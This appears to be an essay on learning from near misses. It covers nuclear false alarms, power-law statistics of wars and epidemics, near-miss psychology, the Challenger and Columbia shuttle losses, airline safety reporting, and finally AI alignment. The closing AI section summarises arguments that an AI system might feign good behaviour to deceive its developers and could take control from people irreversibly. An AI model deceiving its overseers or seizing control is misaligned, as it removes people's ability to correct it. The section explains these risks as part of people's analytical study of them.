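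A simplified version shows why crises matter so much. Suppose that a serious false alarm occurs once every ten years, that one year in twenty brings a crisis, and that leaders would launch after half of the alarms in a crisis and none of the others. The risk of accidental war is then

0.1 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0025

or 0.25 per cent a year. But this assumes that alarms are no more common in a crisis than at other times. The autumn of 1962 suggests that they are, since forces on high alert do more things that can go wrong or look threatening. If alarms were five times as frequent in a crisis, the risk would rise to 1.25 per cent a year.

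In 2018, Baum and colleagues tried to cover every route to nuclear war and identified 14. In some, a state decides to strike first. In others, it believes it is retaliating, perhaps because a warning system has failed or because it has mistaken a military exercise, an accident or a terrorist's bomb for an attack by another state. In their model, each state has an inclination to use nuclear weapons, which rises and falls with events, and a threshold that the inclination has to cross. Both are uncertain, and the chance of war at any moment is the chance that the inclination exceeds the threshold. A false alarm raises the inclination, while a strong norm against using nuclear weapons raises the threshold.

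They also collected 60 historical incidents, perhaps the largest such set at the time, but didn't calculate a probability from them because that would have meant deciding how close each incident came to war, which experts such as Lewis and Tertrais disagree about. Their decision seems right. A model can combine such judgements consistently and show which of them matter most, but its results would still be based on judgements rather than measurements.

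### Whose caution the record describes

Most of the known alarms involved American or Soviet officers, whose organisations had years to practise and argue about procedure. Some of the newer nuclear states have had less time. During the Kargil conflict in 1999, when Pakistani troops crossed into Indian-held Kashmir, Pakistan moved nuclear weapons out of storage. Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, said he learned of this from the American president, Bill Clinton. Sharif blamed the head of the army, Pervez Musharraf, who insisted that Sharif had known all about the incursion into Kargil. The fighting ended after Clinton persuaded Sharif to withdraw. Outside help may have mattered more than luck here, but a country can't be certain of getting it next time.

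McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, points out that many leaders of new nuclear powers run personal regimes, where institutions and public opinion restrain them less, so their own habits of mind matter more. She is particularly concerned about overconfidence in their own judgement. Petrov doubted a machine, and Arkhipov was able to argue with his captain, but a subordinate may find it much harder to contradict a ruler who appoints and dismisses every general. The caution of earlier officers is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if such a ruler received a false warning.

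## Wars and epidemics: how far the worst so far understates the worst to come

Historians have counted the dead of hundreds of wars and epidemics, but no war has yet been fought with nuclear weapons on both sides. Humanity's recovery from all these disasters shows only that people can survive disasters as large as those they have already had. The next one to set a record could have a much higher death toll.

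### When records fall, and by how much

If wars happen independently and the process producing them never changes, then after n wars the next has a 1/(n + 1) chance of setting a record, because each of the n + 1 wars is equally likely to be the largest. Over the next n wars, the chance of a new record is one half, because the largest of the 2n wars is as likely to come in the second half as in the first. These chances don't depend on the typical size of a war.

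How far the new record exceeds the old one depends on how sizes vary. If someone breaks the record for adult height, it will probably be by a centimetre or two. Wars and epidemics have a heavy tail, a distribution of sizes in which rare, very large events account for much of the total harm. Statisticians often describe such a tail with a power law, in which the chance that an event exceeds size x falls in proportion to x^−a. If the old record is M, the chance that a new record also exceeds some larger size y is

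(y/M)^−a

The median new record is 2^(1/a) times the old record, M. If a is 2, the median is 1.4 times the old record, and a new record has a 1 per cent chance of being at least ten times as large as the old one. If a is 0.5, the median is four times the old record, and the chance of a new record at least ten times as large is 32 per cent.

In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) imagines a United States where heights follow a power law but have the same average as today. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, nearly 60,000 would match the tallest man on record, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone who met people at random would meet many tiny people in a row and might conclude that giants no longer existed.

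### Interstate wars since 1823

The English meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed in the mid-twentieth century that the sizes of wars follow a power law and that wars begin at random at a constant average rate. Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, tested both claims on the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 in the public Correlates of War database, and the data were consistent with both. A new war began every 1.91 years on average. For wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, the exponent a was 0.53.

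The largest war in this database, the Second World War, had 16.6 million battle deaths. If the process that produces wars never changes, the next interstate war has a 1 in 96 chance of exceeding that. There is an even chance that at least one of the next 95 wars will, and at the old rate those wars would take about 180 years. The median new record would be about 60 million battle deaths, 3.7 times the current one. Clauset used the fitted model to estimate a 43 per cent chance per century of at least one war as large as the Second World War.

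Clauset then asked whether the relative peace since 1945 is evidence that the process has changed. He called a war large if it had at least 26,625 battle deaths, as a quarter of the wars did. There were 19 large wars from 1823 to 1939, one every 6.2 years, but only five from 1940 to 2003, one every 12.8 years. Clauset simulated many histories, keeping the dates on which wars began but drawing each war's size at random from the historical sizes. In 62 per cent of the simulations, at least one stretch was as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940.

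That figure makes the long peace look more ordinary than it was, because it counts a peaceful stretch anywhere in the 180 years. People chose 1945 as the starting point because a terrible war had ended and nuclear weapons had appeared, not because they had searched for the quietest period. At the average rate, 64 years would bring about eight large wars. A period picked in advance would have five or fewer about 16 per cent of the time, which is still too often to rule out chance.

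Clauset calculated that the post-war pattern would have to continue for about another 100 years before it became statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Even with no large wars after 2003, that wait would have been only a few decades shorter. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led to a war far above his threshold for a large war.

### Two thousand years of conflict

*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) uses a much longer record of 565 conflicts since the first century, each with more than 3,000 deaths. The record includes civilian deaths and some mass killings by governments. The paper's estimate of a is about 0.67.

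When a is 1 or less, the average size of an event is infinite in theory. In practice, the average of the cases so far keeps jumping as new extremes occur. The true average can't be infinite, because no war can kill more people than exist. Cirillo and Taleb therefore stretched the scale of deaths so that the world population, then 7.2 billion, lay at infinity. They fitted the curve on that scale and converted the result back. For conflicts that killed at least 145,000 people, after adjusting for population growth, the average in the record is 17.7 million deaths. Their estimate of the true average is about twice as high, at 36.9 million, because a limited sample will usually miss the largest events.

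Conflicts with at least five million deaths came 93 years apart on average, so the researchers regarded sixty years without one as no evidence of decline. If such conflicts occur at random, the chance of going sixty years without one is about 52 per cent. But when the researchers adjusted death tolls for population growth, the average wait fell to 35 years, which lowers that chance to 18 per cent.

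They also checked whether the conflicts behaved like independent draws from one distribution. If they did, the number of records should grow with the logarithm of the number of events, so 565 conflicts should produce about seven. The data roughly fitted this pattern, but with so few records the test could easily miss a real change.

### The case that war has declined

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Steven Pinker argued that many kinds of violence have declined, including war, which declined after 1945 and again after the Cold War ended. He knew that the distribution of war deaths has a heavy tail. *After the Hemoclysm*, by Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, quotes him as writing that a war with 100 million deaths is "extremely unlikely" but "not astronomically unlikely". Both sides therefore consider the danger real, and they disagree mainly about whether it has become smaller.

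Spagat and van Weezel (2018), in *On the Decline of War*, criticised Cirillo and Taleb for refusing to let other researchers examine their data. They also pointed out that a model can fit a long record even if the process changed near the end. If a coin has a 50 per cent chance of heads for 500 tosses and a 30 per cent chance for the next 65, someone who tests all 565 tosses together will probably not notice the change.

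Their own analysis covered civil wars as well as wars between states, and measured battle deaths per 100,000 of world population. The First World War killed 499 per 100,000 and the Second 781, while the next deadliest, the American Civil War, killed 52. The two world wars were among 362 wars that began between 1816 and 1945. If each later war had the same 2 in 362 chance of being that deadly, there was a 31 per cent chance that none of the 212 wars from 1946 to 2007 would reach that level. That probability is too high to reject the hypothesis that the risk stayed the same.

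The absence of wars on the scale of the world wars since 1945 is modest evidence that they have become practically impossible, although Cirillo wrote in *Forecasting* (2020) that a few decades of relative peace mean "nothing statistically". If such wars had become practically impossible, their absence would have been certain, compared with a 31 per cent chance if nothing had changed. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 3 to 1 in favour of the change. The evidence for a smaller change, such as a halving of the risk, would be weaker.

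When Spagat and van Weezel moved the dividing line from 1945 to 1950, they could often reject the hypothesis that nothing had changed. But the move put the Korean War and the later phase of the Chinese Civil War in the earlier, more violent period, and choosing a date after seeing the data can make a change look more convincing than it is.

Other researchers have used algorithms to find the date. In work reported by PRIO, the statisticians Céline Cunen and Nils Lid Hjort found that the clearest change in interstate wars came in 1965, but the best candidate in their later paper with Håvard Nygård was 1950. *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2020) allowed for several changes and found them in the nineteenth century, around the two world wars and near the end of the Cold War. This is evidence against a constant process, but it gives little reason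 to expect the peace to last, because some of the changes were for the worse.

Spagat and van Weezel's result depends on measuring deaths as a share of population. Clauset objects that this measure makes violence appear to fall almost automatically, because population has grown so much, and that nobody would expect a doubling of Canada's population to make a war in Yemen deadlier. Absolute numbers are better for asking whether people have become less warlike, but the share is more relevant to an irreversible catastrophe, because recovery depends on how many people are left.

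Some of the dispute comes from the Correlates of War database. Spagat and colleagues note that it includes interstate wars from before the First World War only if Britain or France recognised both sides as states, so it has none in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913. They used a newer database, Project Mars, with 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011, and found that new wars became much less frequent after 1950. This is probably the best evidence for a decline, although Project Mars doesn't cover purely guerrilla wars.

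Doctors now save many soldiers who would once have died of their wounds. The political scientists Tanisha Fazal and Paul Poast argue that part of the decline in battle deaths is therefore an illusion. Spagat and colleagues reply that saving lives helps explain the decline and is no reason to dismiss it. Both points are fair, but a war that kills fewer people because of better hospitals could become much deadlier if the hospitals stopped working.

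### How a war becomes enormous

A war could become very large because it starts with intense fighting, lasts a long time or escalates. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) compares these explanations using estimates of yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008. For each war, the researchers divided each year's deaths by the previous year's. Deaths often stayed the same from one year to the next, but occasionally they rose or fell by a factor of 10 or even 100. In civil wars, large rises were about as common as equally large falls.

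Year-to-year changes in a war's death toll multiply, so a war that kills 5,000 people in its first year and grows tenfold in each of the next two kills 500,000 in its third. Models without escalation could not produce wars as large as the ones that happened. Civil wars tended to de-escalate once they became very large, while wars between states remained at risk of escalating further. But the evidence on wars between states is thin, with only 97 year-to-year changes from 18 wars.

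If leaders have learned to stop wars escalating, the share of wars that become very deadly could have fallen even if wars are as common as before. Spagat and colleagues describe how leaders might have learned this from the Korean War. Before it, American leaders had given little thought to fighting a limited war. In Korea, each side tried to conquer the other's half of the country and failed, with terrible loss of life, and afterwards the superpowers were more careful not to upset the balance between them. Optimists can cite this mechanism, but the lesson came from a war that people could recover from.

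### Epidemics

In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020), Cirillo and Taleb applied their method to 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median epidemic killed 76,000 people, but the average was 4.9 million because of a few enormous ones such as the Black Death. They estimated that *a* is about 0.62 and the true average is about 7 million.

The estimate is very uncertain because there are so few large epidemics. Given the standard error Cirillo and Taleb report, a could be roughly 0.4 to 1.7, so the median new record could be 1.5 to 6 times the old one.

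The physicist Álvaro Corral reanalysed the same epidemics in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020). He found that a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve, fits them just as well. Its tail is also heavy, but falls faster at extreme sizes, and its average is finite. A power law fitted adequately only for the 21 epidemics with more than 350,000 deaths, and its exponent kept changing as Corral raised that cut-off.

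*Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) covers 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. It leaves out later epidemics because vaccines and drugs had ended some of them. Intensity, the share of the world's population that an epidemic killed per year, was known for 182 of the 395 and followed a power law with an exponent of about 0.71.

Unlike the other researchers, Marani and colleagues let the rate of new epidemics change over time, and it varied ninefold. The 1918 influenza killed 5.7 people per 1,000 a year. They calculated that an epidemic at least that intense would come once in 91 years at the rate of new epidemics at the time, but once in 400 years at the rate between 2000 and 2019. At the more recent rate, an epidemic as intense as Covid-19 was by mid-2021 would come once in 59 years. If environmental change tripled the rate at which new diseases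 emerge, an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza would come once in 127 years.

The table shows what the fitted power laws imply about the next record in each dataset, assuming the process doesn't change and the new record is still far below the world's population.

| Record | Estimate of a | Median new record | Chance that a new record is at least 10 times the old one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interstate wars, 1823–2003 (Clauset) | 0.53 | 3.7 times the old one | 30% |
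| Conflicts since the first century (Cirillo and Taleb) | 0.67 | 2.8 times | 22% |
| Epidemics since 429 BC (Cirillo and Taleb) | 0.62 | 3.1 times | 24% |
| Intensity of epidemics, 1600–1945 (Marani and colleagues) | 0.71 | 2.6 times | 19% |

The estimates are fairly similar, and the choice of curve makes little difference to the median. With Corral's log-normal, the median epidemic deadlier than the Black Death would kill about 2.5 times as many people. So anyone who plans only for a repeat of the worst war or epidemic so far is probably preparing for too small a disaster.

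### Far beyond the data

The curves' estimates differ more for larger disasters. Cirillo and Taleb's data put the Black Death at about 137 million deaths, so an epidemic fifty times as deadly would kill nearly 7 billion people. Under an ordinary power law with their exponent, an epidemic that broke the record would have a 9 per cent chance of being that deadly. The chance is about 5 per cent under their version with a limit at the world's population, and about 3 per cent under Corral's log-normal. No past epidemic came near that size, so we can't tell from the record which curve is right.

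Even the death tolls recorded for older wars may be wrong. Estimates for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China range from 8 to 36 million deaths. They once relied on tax censuses, whose counts may have fallen partly because fewer tax collectors were left to count people. For the Taiping rebellion in nineteenth-century China, Fagan and colleagues found totals from 10 million to 70 million, while the Correlates of War lists about 111,000 battle deaths for the part of the war it covers.

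Cirillo and Taleb showed that random errors and missing conflicts hardly change their exponent. But under a power law, the predicted next record is a multiple of the old one, so an error in the old record puts the prediction off by the same proportion. In their data, the war of the Three Kingdoms in China, which ended in 280, killed the largest share of humanity, about 19 per cent. Three times that share would be more than half of everyone alive, while three times the share that died in the Second World War would be about 10 per cent.

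The conditions that produced past disasters have also changed. Cirillo and Taleb point out that a war in ancient Italy could not have killed anyone in Australia, whereas a modern war could spread across the world. But drugs and vaccines can now stop some diseases that once killed many people. Marani and colleagues' curve describes epidemics without such treatments, so it may overstate the danger from a disease that doctors can treat.

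In a conference abstract, Marani and colleagues extended their curve to a pandemic that kills most of the world's people. Assuming that a vaccine would take a year, they estimated that such pandemics would now come less than 12,000 years apart on average. This goes far beyond the evidence. Killing half of humanity in a year means 500 deaths per 1,000 people, about 88 times the intensity of the 1918 influenza, the most intense epidemic on their list. By a rough calculation with the exponent a at 0.71, that would be about 24 times as rare as an epidemic as intense as 1918's, or once in roughly 9,600 years.

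That answer assumes that whatever lets an epidemic kill one person in 200 also lets it kill one in two. This might be false, for example if people isolate themselves once they see how deadly a disease is, or if a pathogen that kills so many of its hosts can't spread as far. The answer might also understate the risk from a pathogen that someone designed to avoid those limits. A power law without an upper limit gives a disaster of any size some chance, so we can't tell from the curve whether a disease or a war could kill everyone.

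## How people and organisations read a near miss

A near miss might warn people of an irreversible catastrophe before it happens. It can also reassure the people who come through it, sometimes with good reason.

### What a harmless escape should change

Suppose workers at a chemical plant sometimes overfill a tank, and an overfilled tank sometimes explodes. As with nuclear alarms, the yearly risk is the rate of overfills multiplied by the chance that an overfill causes an explosion. The plant has run for ten years without an explosion. The table shows how many explosions a year the managers should expect, depending on the number of overfills so far and what the managers knew beforehand.

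| Overfills in ten years | If managers know that 1 overfill in 20 causes an explosion | If managers know nothing about that share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.083 |
| 50 | 0.25 | 0.096 |

The right-hand column uses Laplace's rule of succession.

For managers who know how likely an overfill is to cause an explosion, each overfill is a warning. For managers who don't, a harmless overfill is evidence both that overfills are common and that they rarely cause explosions, and after many of them these two effects on the plant's estimated risk almost cancel. More near misses never make the plant as a whole look safer, but they can make the next overfill look safer. The managers' estimate of the chance that it will cause an explosion falls from 1 in 3 after one harmless overfill to 1 in 52 after fifty.

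Someone already facing a dangerous event, such as an approaching hurricane, may have good reason to be calmer if similar past events did no harm, but much less reason if they know the odds. To find out whether near misses make people too calm, researchers have to tell participants the odds and see whether a past escape still changes their decisions.

### A lucky manager and a rover on Mars

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, first examined how luck affects people's judgement of someone else. They asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a fictional manager in charge of an unmanned spacecraft. Short of time, the manager had not investigated a possible design flaw. In one version the mission succeeded. In another the flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft could keep sending data because the sun happened to be in the right position.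 In the third the sun was in the wrong position and the mission failed.

Participants rated the lucky manager about the same as the successful one, and both well above the one who failed, even though the manager made the same decisions in every version. If anything, they should have rated the lucky manager lower than the successful one, because those who read about the lucky manager knew that the flaw was real.

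Next, the researchers had participants operate a simulated Mars rover. Everyone saw the same data on how often storms damaged the wheels, but the near-miss group also read a paragraph saying that the rover had come through earlier storms. Student participants earned money according to their results. *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011), a Harvard Business Review article by Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen, gives the figures. A severe storm was almost certain, and it had a 40 per cent chance of wrecking the wheels. Three-quarters of the near-miss group chose to drive on, compared with 13 per cent of the others.

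Dillon and Tinsley concluded that the near-miss group had not necessarily lowered its estimate of the probability. People felt safer, and acted on the feeling, while still accepting roughly the same odds. Dillon and Tinsley also considered another explanation, that the group had reasoned that the 40 per cent figure was too high. Suppose a student thought the true chance was equally likely to be 40 per cent or only 5 per cent. Coming through one storm should lower the student's overall estimate from 22.5 to 18.5 per cent, and coming through three should lower it to 12 per cent, which could be enough to change a close decision.

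### Whether it "almost happened"

The same pattern appeared with floods and hurricanes. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* describes experiments by Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin with members of the public and professional risk experts. Among the experts as well as the public, people with a past near miss bought less flood insurance than people without one, and some bought none. They were also less willing to evacuate before a hurricane.

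The details of a near miss can change how people respond. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin tested decisions about evacuating a home, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. People took more risk after a near miss they saw as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions after one they saw as a disaster that almost happened. In *Close encounters*, Dillon calls these "resilient" and "vulnerable" near misses. A hurricane that leaves the whole street untouched suggests that the houses are strong, while one that does visible harm nearby reminds people of what could have happened to them.

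Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, found the difference again in another hurricane experiment. People who had read about a harmless near miss were less likely to protect themselves than people who had read about one with obvious signs of danger, or about no near miss at all. The harmless version made people more optimistic in general, which helped explain their choices, but it did not change their willingness to take risks. A frightening near miss may therefore prevent complacency without making people more careful than they would have been otherwise.

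Some people are also more inclined than others to see an escape as a warning. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-item questionnaire that measures this tendency, based on the answers of 298 people recruited online. Their scores helped predict how they would respond to a hypothetical near miss. Two officers could therefore draw opposite lessons from the same false alarm, even if both knew all the facts.

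The "near-miss effect" in gambling is a separate claim that nearly winning, as when a slot machine shows two cherries and a lemon, keeps people playing. *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* (Pisklak, Yong and Spetch, 2019) reports mixed results and failed replications in earlier research, and no such effect in its own experiments with pigeons and people. These findings don't cast doubt on the hurricane experiments, which concern whether people take precautions after escaping harm.

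### Losses that people avoided

Nearly all the hurricane experiments come from the same small group of researchers and use imaginary events. Meyer (2012), in *Failing to Learn from Experience about Catastrophes*, tested a related idea by paying people to learn how much to spend on protection against simulated hurricanes. Robert Meyer, of the Wharton School in Pennsylvania, started with a model of someone who can fit storm shutters each year. The shutters cost less than the average loss they prevent, so the best policy is to fit them every time. Someone who learns by trial and error instead follows the rule

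new chance of fitting shutters = α × old chance + (1 − α) × lesson

where α is the force of habit. The lesson equals 1 after a storm and a smaller number after a quiet year, depending on how vividly the person imagines what a storm would have done. In one of Meyer's examples, a storm comes one year in five, α is 0.6, and the lesson of a quiet year is 0.2. The person then fits shutters in only 36 per cent of years on average. After a storm the chance might jump to 62 per cent, but three quiet years would bring it down to 45, 35 and then 29 per cent.

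Meyer's participants behaved rather like this, spending more after losses and less after a period without any, even if their own protection had prevented the losses. If people learn no more from a storm their shutters withstand than from a quiet year, the average in the example falls from 36 to 31 per cent. Successful protection then makes protection seem less necessary, as the repairs to computers before 2000 may have done. In a second experiment, where improvements to the imaginary homes were permanent, participants ended up with much better protection, but only after several avoidable losses, and it was still less than would have minimised their losses.

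Evidence from real hurricanes is less clear. In 2019, Hurricane Dorian threatened Florida as a Category 5 storm and then turned away. *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian* (De Wolf, Robinson and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 871 residents as the storm approached, with 255 of them questioned again some months later. Their average worry about flooding fell from 2.6 to 2.4 on the survey's scale (p = 0.017), but their estimates of how likely a flood was did not change significantly. This fits the idea that a near miss changes how people feel about a risk more than how likely they say it is.

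It is weak support, though. People naturally worry more while a hurricane is heading towards them, and de Wolf and colleagues had no comparison group that Dorian hadn't threatened. They also tested four measures of how people saw the risk, and the p-value for the fall in worry isn't below 0.0125, the threshold under a common correction for four tests.

Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied what people did rather than how they felt. In July 1996, many people in South Carolina left home because of Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Less than two months later, Hurricane Fran approached. Their study, which Dillon discusses, found no sign of a "cry wolf" effect, in which the unnecessary evacuation would have led people to ignore the next warning. Bertha played only a minor part in people's decisions about whether to leave again.

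House buyers can become more cautious after a near miss. Bakkensen, Ding and Ma cite a study of a county that a hurricane narrowly missed, where the price of homes in flood zones fell 19 per cent relative to other homes. Buyers had presumably seen the damage elsewhere, so they may have seen the storm as a disaster that almost happened to them. Their caution may not last, since in two places that did flood, the effect on prices disappeared within about six years.

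In experiments, people tend to become complacent after a near miss, but official warnings, news of damage nearby and the features of the next storm can all outweigh that tendency.

### Damaged seals on the space shuttle

Even an organisation with trained engineers may be no better than a householder at reading near misses. The best-known evidence is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986.

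Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets against hot gas. After the second flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one of the rings, though the design allowed for no erosion. More rings came back damaged from later flights, but every crew returned safely, and managers began to treat the damage as something they understood. In one case the erosion was a third of the depth at which tests showed a ring would fail, and managers described this as a safety factor of three.

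Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, rejected this reasoning in an appendix to its report. Suppose engineers design a bridge to carry a load without cracking, and a beam cracks a third of the way through. The bridge still stands, but it has no safety factor, because its designers didn't expect any crack and don't know how far the next one will go.

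Feynman also found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. The higher figures came from working engineers and the lowest from managers. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

The 24 flights before the Challenger disaster could not settle whether the engineers or the managers had the better estimate of the shuttle's failure rate, for the same reason that it is so hard to prove by testing that software will run reliably for a billion hours. A run of 24 safe flights had a 79 per cent chance at the engineers' rate and was almost certain at the managers', so it favoured the managers' estimate by less than 1.3 to 1. With the loss of the 25th flight included, the record favours the engineers' estimate by nearly 800 to 1. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and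 lost two shuttles, or about one in every 68 missions.

The damaged rings contained much more information than the count of safe flights. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, warned that cold weather could stop the rings from sealing. Vice's *How mistakes were made* quotes NASA manager Larry Mulloy's reply, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch — next April?" Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers and approved the launch.

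The engineers' case looked weak partly because they compared temperatures only for flights with damaged rings, and damage had occurred in both cool and warm weather. The presidential commission added the flights without damage. Three of the 20 flights with a joint temperature of at least 66 °F (19 °C) had damaged rings, compared with all four colder flights. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four colder ones was well below 1 per cent. Leaving out the undamaged flights had hidden this pattern, much as a list of averted disasters hides how often people failed to avert one.

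### How damage became normal

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that people at NASA and Thiokol had mostly followed the rules, though she had expected to find something like reckless managers ignoring a clear danger. She described a process she called the "normalization of deviance". Engineers found damage that the design did not allow for and officially recognised it as a risk. They studied it, found reasons to think the joint would still work, and formally accepted the risk. The shuttle then flew and came back, so the next group of reviewers started from a wider idea of what was acceptable.

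Each decision was fairly reasonable given the one before. The signs of danger were often ambiguous, and some flights had no damage. The people who knew most about the joints could not always pass on their doubts, because information was simplified and stated with more certainty as it moved up the organisation. NASA was also under pressure to keep to its schedule. Jones (2019) suggests in *Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering* that the success of the Apollo moon landings had already made the agency overconfident and careless.

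Vaughan's account is more worrying than a story about bad managers, because replacing the managers would not have solved the problem. It also resembles one of the two views Sagan compares, that accidents should be expected even in disciplined organisations.

NASA redesigned the joints after Challenger, and they never caused another accident. But insulating foam kept breaking off the shuttle's fuel tank and hitting the spacecraft, which the design rules did not permit either. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, foam had come off on more than 80 per cent of the flights with usable pictures. Since the shuttles kept returning, managers came to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. In October 2002, a large piece of foam dented part of a booster, and NASA kept flying.

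On 16 January 2003, another large piece of foam hit the left wing of the shuttle Columbia during its launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not pursue them. Hot gas entered the damaged wing during the return to Earth, and all seven astronauts died, as seven had on Challenger. The investigation board devoted a chapter of its report to the similarities between the two accidents.

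NASA flew 87 missions between the Challenger and Columbia accidents without losing a shuttle. Even if the risk had stayed at 1 in 100 per mission, the chance of such a run was 42 per cent, so the run was weak evidence that the agency had become much safer. An organisation can recover from a failure and still learn too narrow a lesson, as NASA did when it learned about O-rings from Challenger but didn't change how it treated other warnings.

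Tinsley writes that near misses come before many, and perhaps most, man-made disasters. Not every near miss predicts a disaster, though. Investigators know after an accident which warning to look for, but engineers beforehand have to pick it out from many other faults, most of which will never hurt anyone. The shuttle had thousands of parts whose failure could destroy it, and stopping flights for every oddity would have ended the programme. But the foam and the O-rings were important even without hindsight, because both broke an explicit design rule, in a part where failure could kill the crew, and nobody fully understood why.

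### Why airlines did better

The strongest evidence that people can learn from near misses comes from airlines. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

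In 1976 the United States opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which takes confidential accounts of mistakes from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. NASA runs it, partly because NASA has no power to punish pilots. The system's staff remove names and look for hazards that several people have described. The aviation regulator generally does not fine or suspend people who promptly report an unintentional violation. The system has received more than two million reports. Robert Mittelstaedt, a management scholar and pilot, told Knowledge at Wharton that businesses rarely examine their own failures so carefully.

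Flying has become far safer over the same period. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra's *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024) puts the worldwide risk of death per passenger boarding at 1 in 350,000 in 1968–77 and 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Incident reports were not the only cause. Engines, radar, cockpit warnings and pilot training also improved, and engineers learned a great deal from the crashes themselves. But the industry would have struggled to cut its risk to about a fortieth if near misses had mainly made it complacent.

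PsyPost's *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* describes evidence that pilots may make the same mistake as participants in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, judging a decision by its outcome. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) reports a similar weakness in American airlines from 1990 to 2007. The airlines improved after accidents, including those of other airlines, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear sign of danger.

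Collecting reports is also not enough if nobody acts on them. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board then counted 85 occasions since October 2021 on which a helicopter and an airliner had passed within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically. By the rule of three, 85 passes without a collision put an upper limit of about 3.5 per cent on the chance of a collision each time, which is not reassuring when such passes happened about once every two weeks.

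The airlines' success depended on conditions that may not exist for other dangers. Airlines fly so often that a fault that occurs once in a million flights will appear dozens of times a year. The shuttle flew 135 times in 30 years, and the world's airlines make that many flights in about two minutes. Pilots on different continents fly the same types of aircraft, so a warning from one crew can help thousands of others. Nuclear alarms are much rarer, and governments have often kept them secret.

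Airlines can also survive their failures, which leaves time to learn from a crash when a near miss has not been enough. In October 2018, a system on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX kept pushing the nose down, but the crew switched it off and landed. They left important details out of their report, and the next day the same aircraft crashed with a different crew, killing 189 people. The model stayed in service until a similar crash in Ethiopia killed another 157 people in March 2019. Regulators then grounded it around the world, and Boeing changed the system before it carried passengers again.

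## Artificial intelligence: whether recoverable failures prepare people for an irreversible one

Like airlines, developers of artificial intelligence (AI) can learn from their failures, and they had several serious ones in 2026. But some researchers fear that a future AI system could permanently take control from people. That catastrophe would be irreversible, so any lessons for preventing it would have to come from weaker systems.

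Alignment is the technical problem of getting an AI system to act reliably as its developers intend and to respect the limits they set.

### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, made the pessimistic case in *AGI Ruin* (2022). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Yudkowsky argued that developers must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system capable enough to kill everyone if its aims are wrong. They can learn a lot from weaker systems beforehand, but if they failed on that try, nobody would be left to correct the mistake.

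He thinks the problem is solvable, and expects that people would find out which ideas work if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. He would even accept a powerful system with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. He is pessimistic because he thinks people will get only one attempt, and will have to make it soon. He expects that within about two years of the first developer becoming able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, so one developer's restraint would only delay the danger.

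Yudkowsky gives reasons why lessons from weaker systems may not apply to more powerful ones. Developers usually train a system by letting it act, scoring the result and adjusting it. They can't do this with actions that would kill them, so they have to train the system in safe conditions and hope that it still behaves well in dangerous ones. A more intelligent system also has more options, so new problems may appear and old ones that seemed fixed may return.

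A system might also learn to look well behaved to deceive its developers. Yudkowsky guesses that about half of the problems on the full list would first appear after this one. By then, good behaviour would no longer be reliable evidence of good aims.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and in an online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*. They imagine someone who is thinking of making a co-worker, Bob, dictator of the country and first tests him as mock dictator of a town. Bob may behave well while the townspeople can still remove him, but that is poor evidence of what he would do with an army. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* calls this the King Lear problem, after Shakespeare's king, who misjudged how his daughters would treat him once they had his power.

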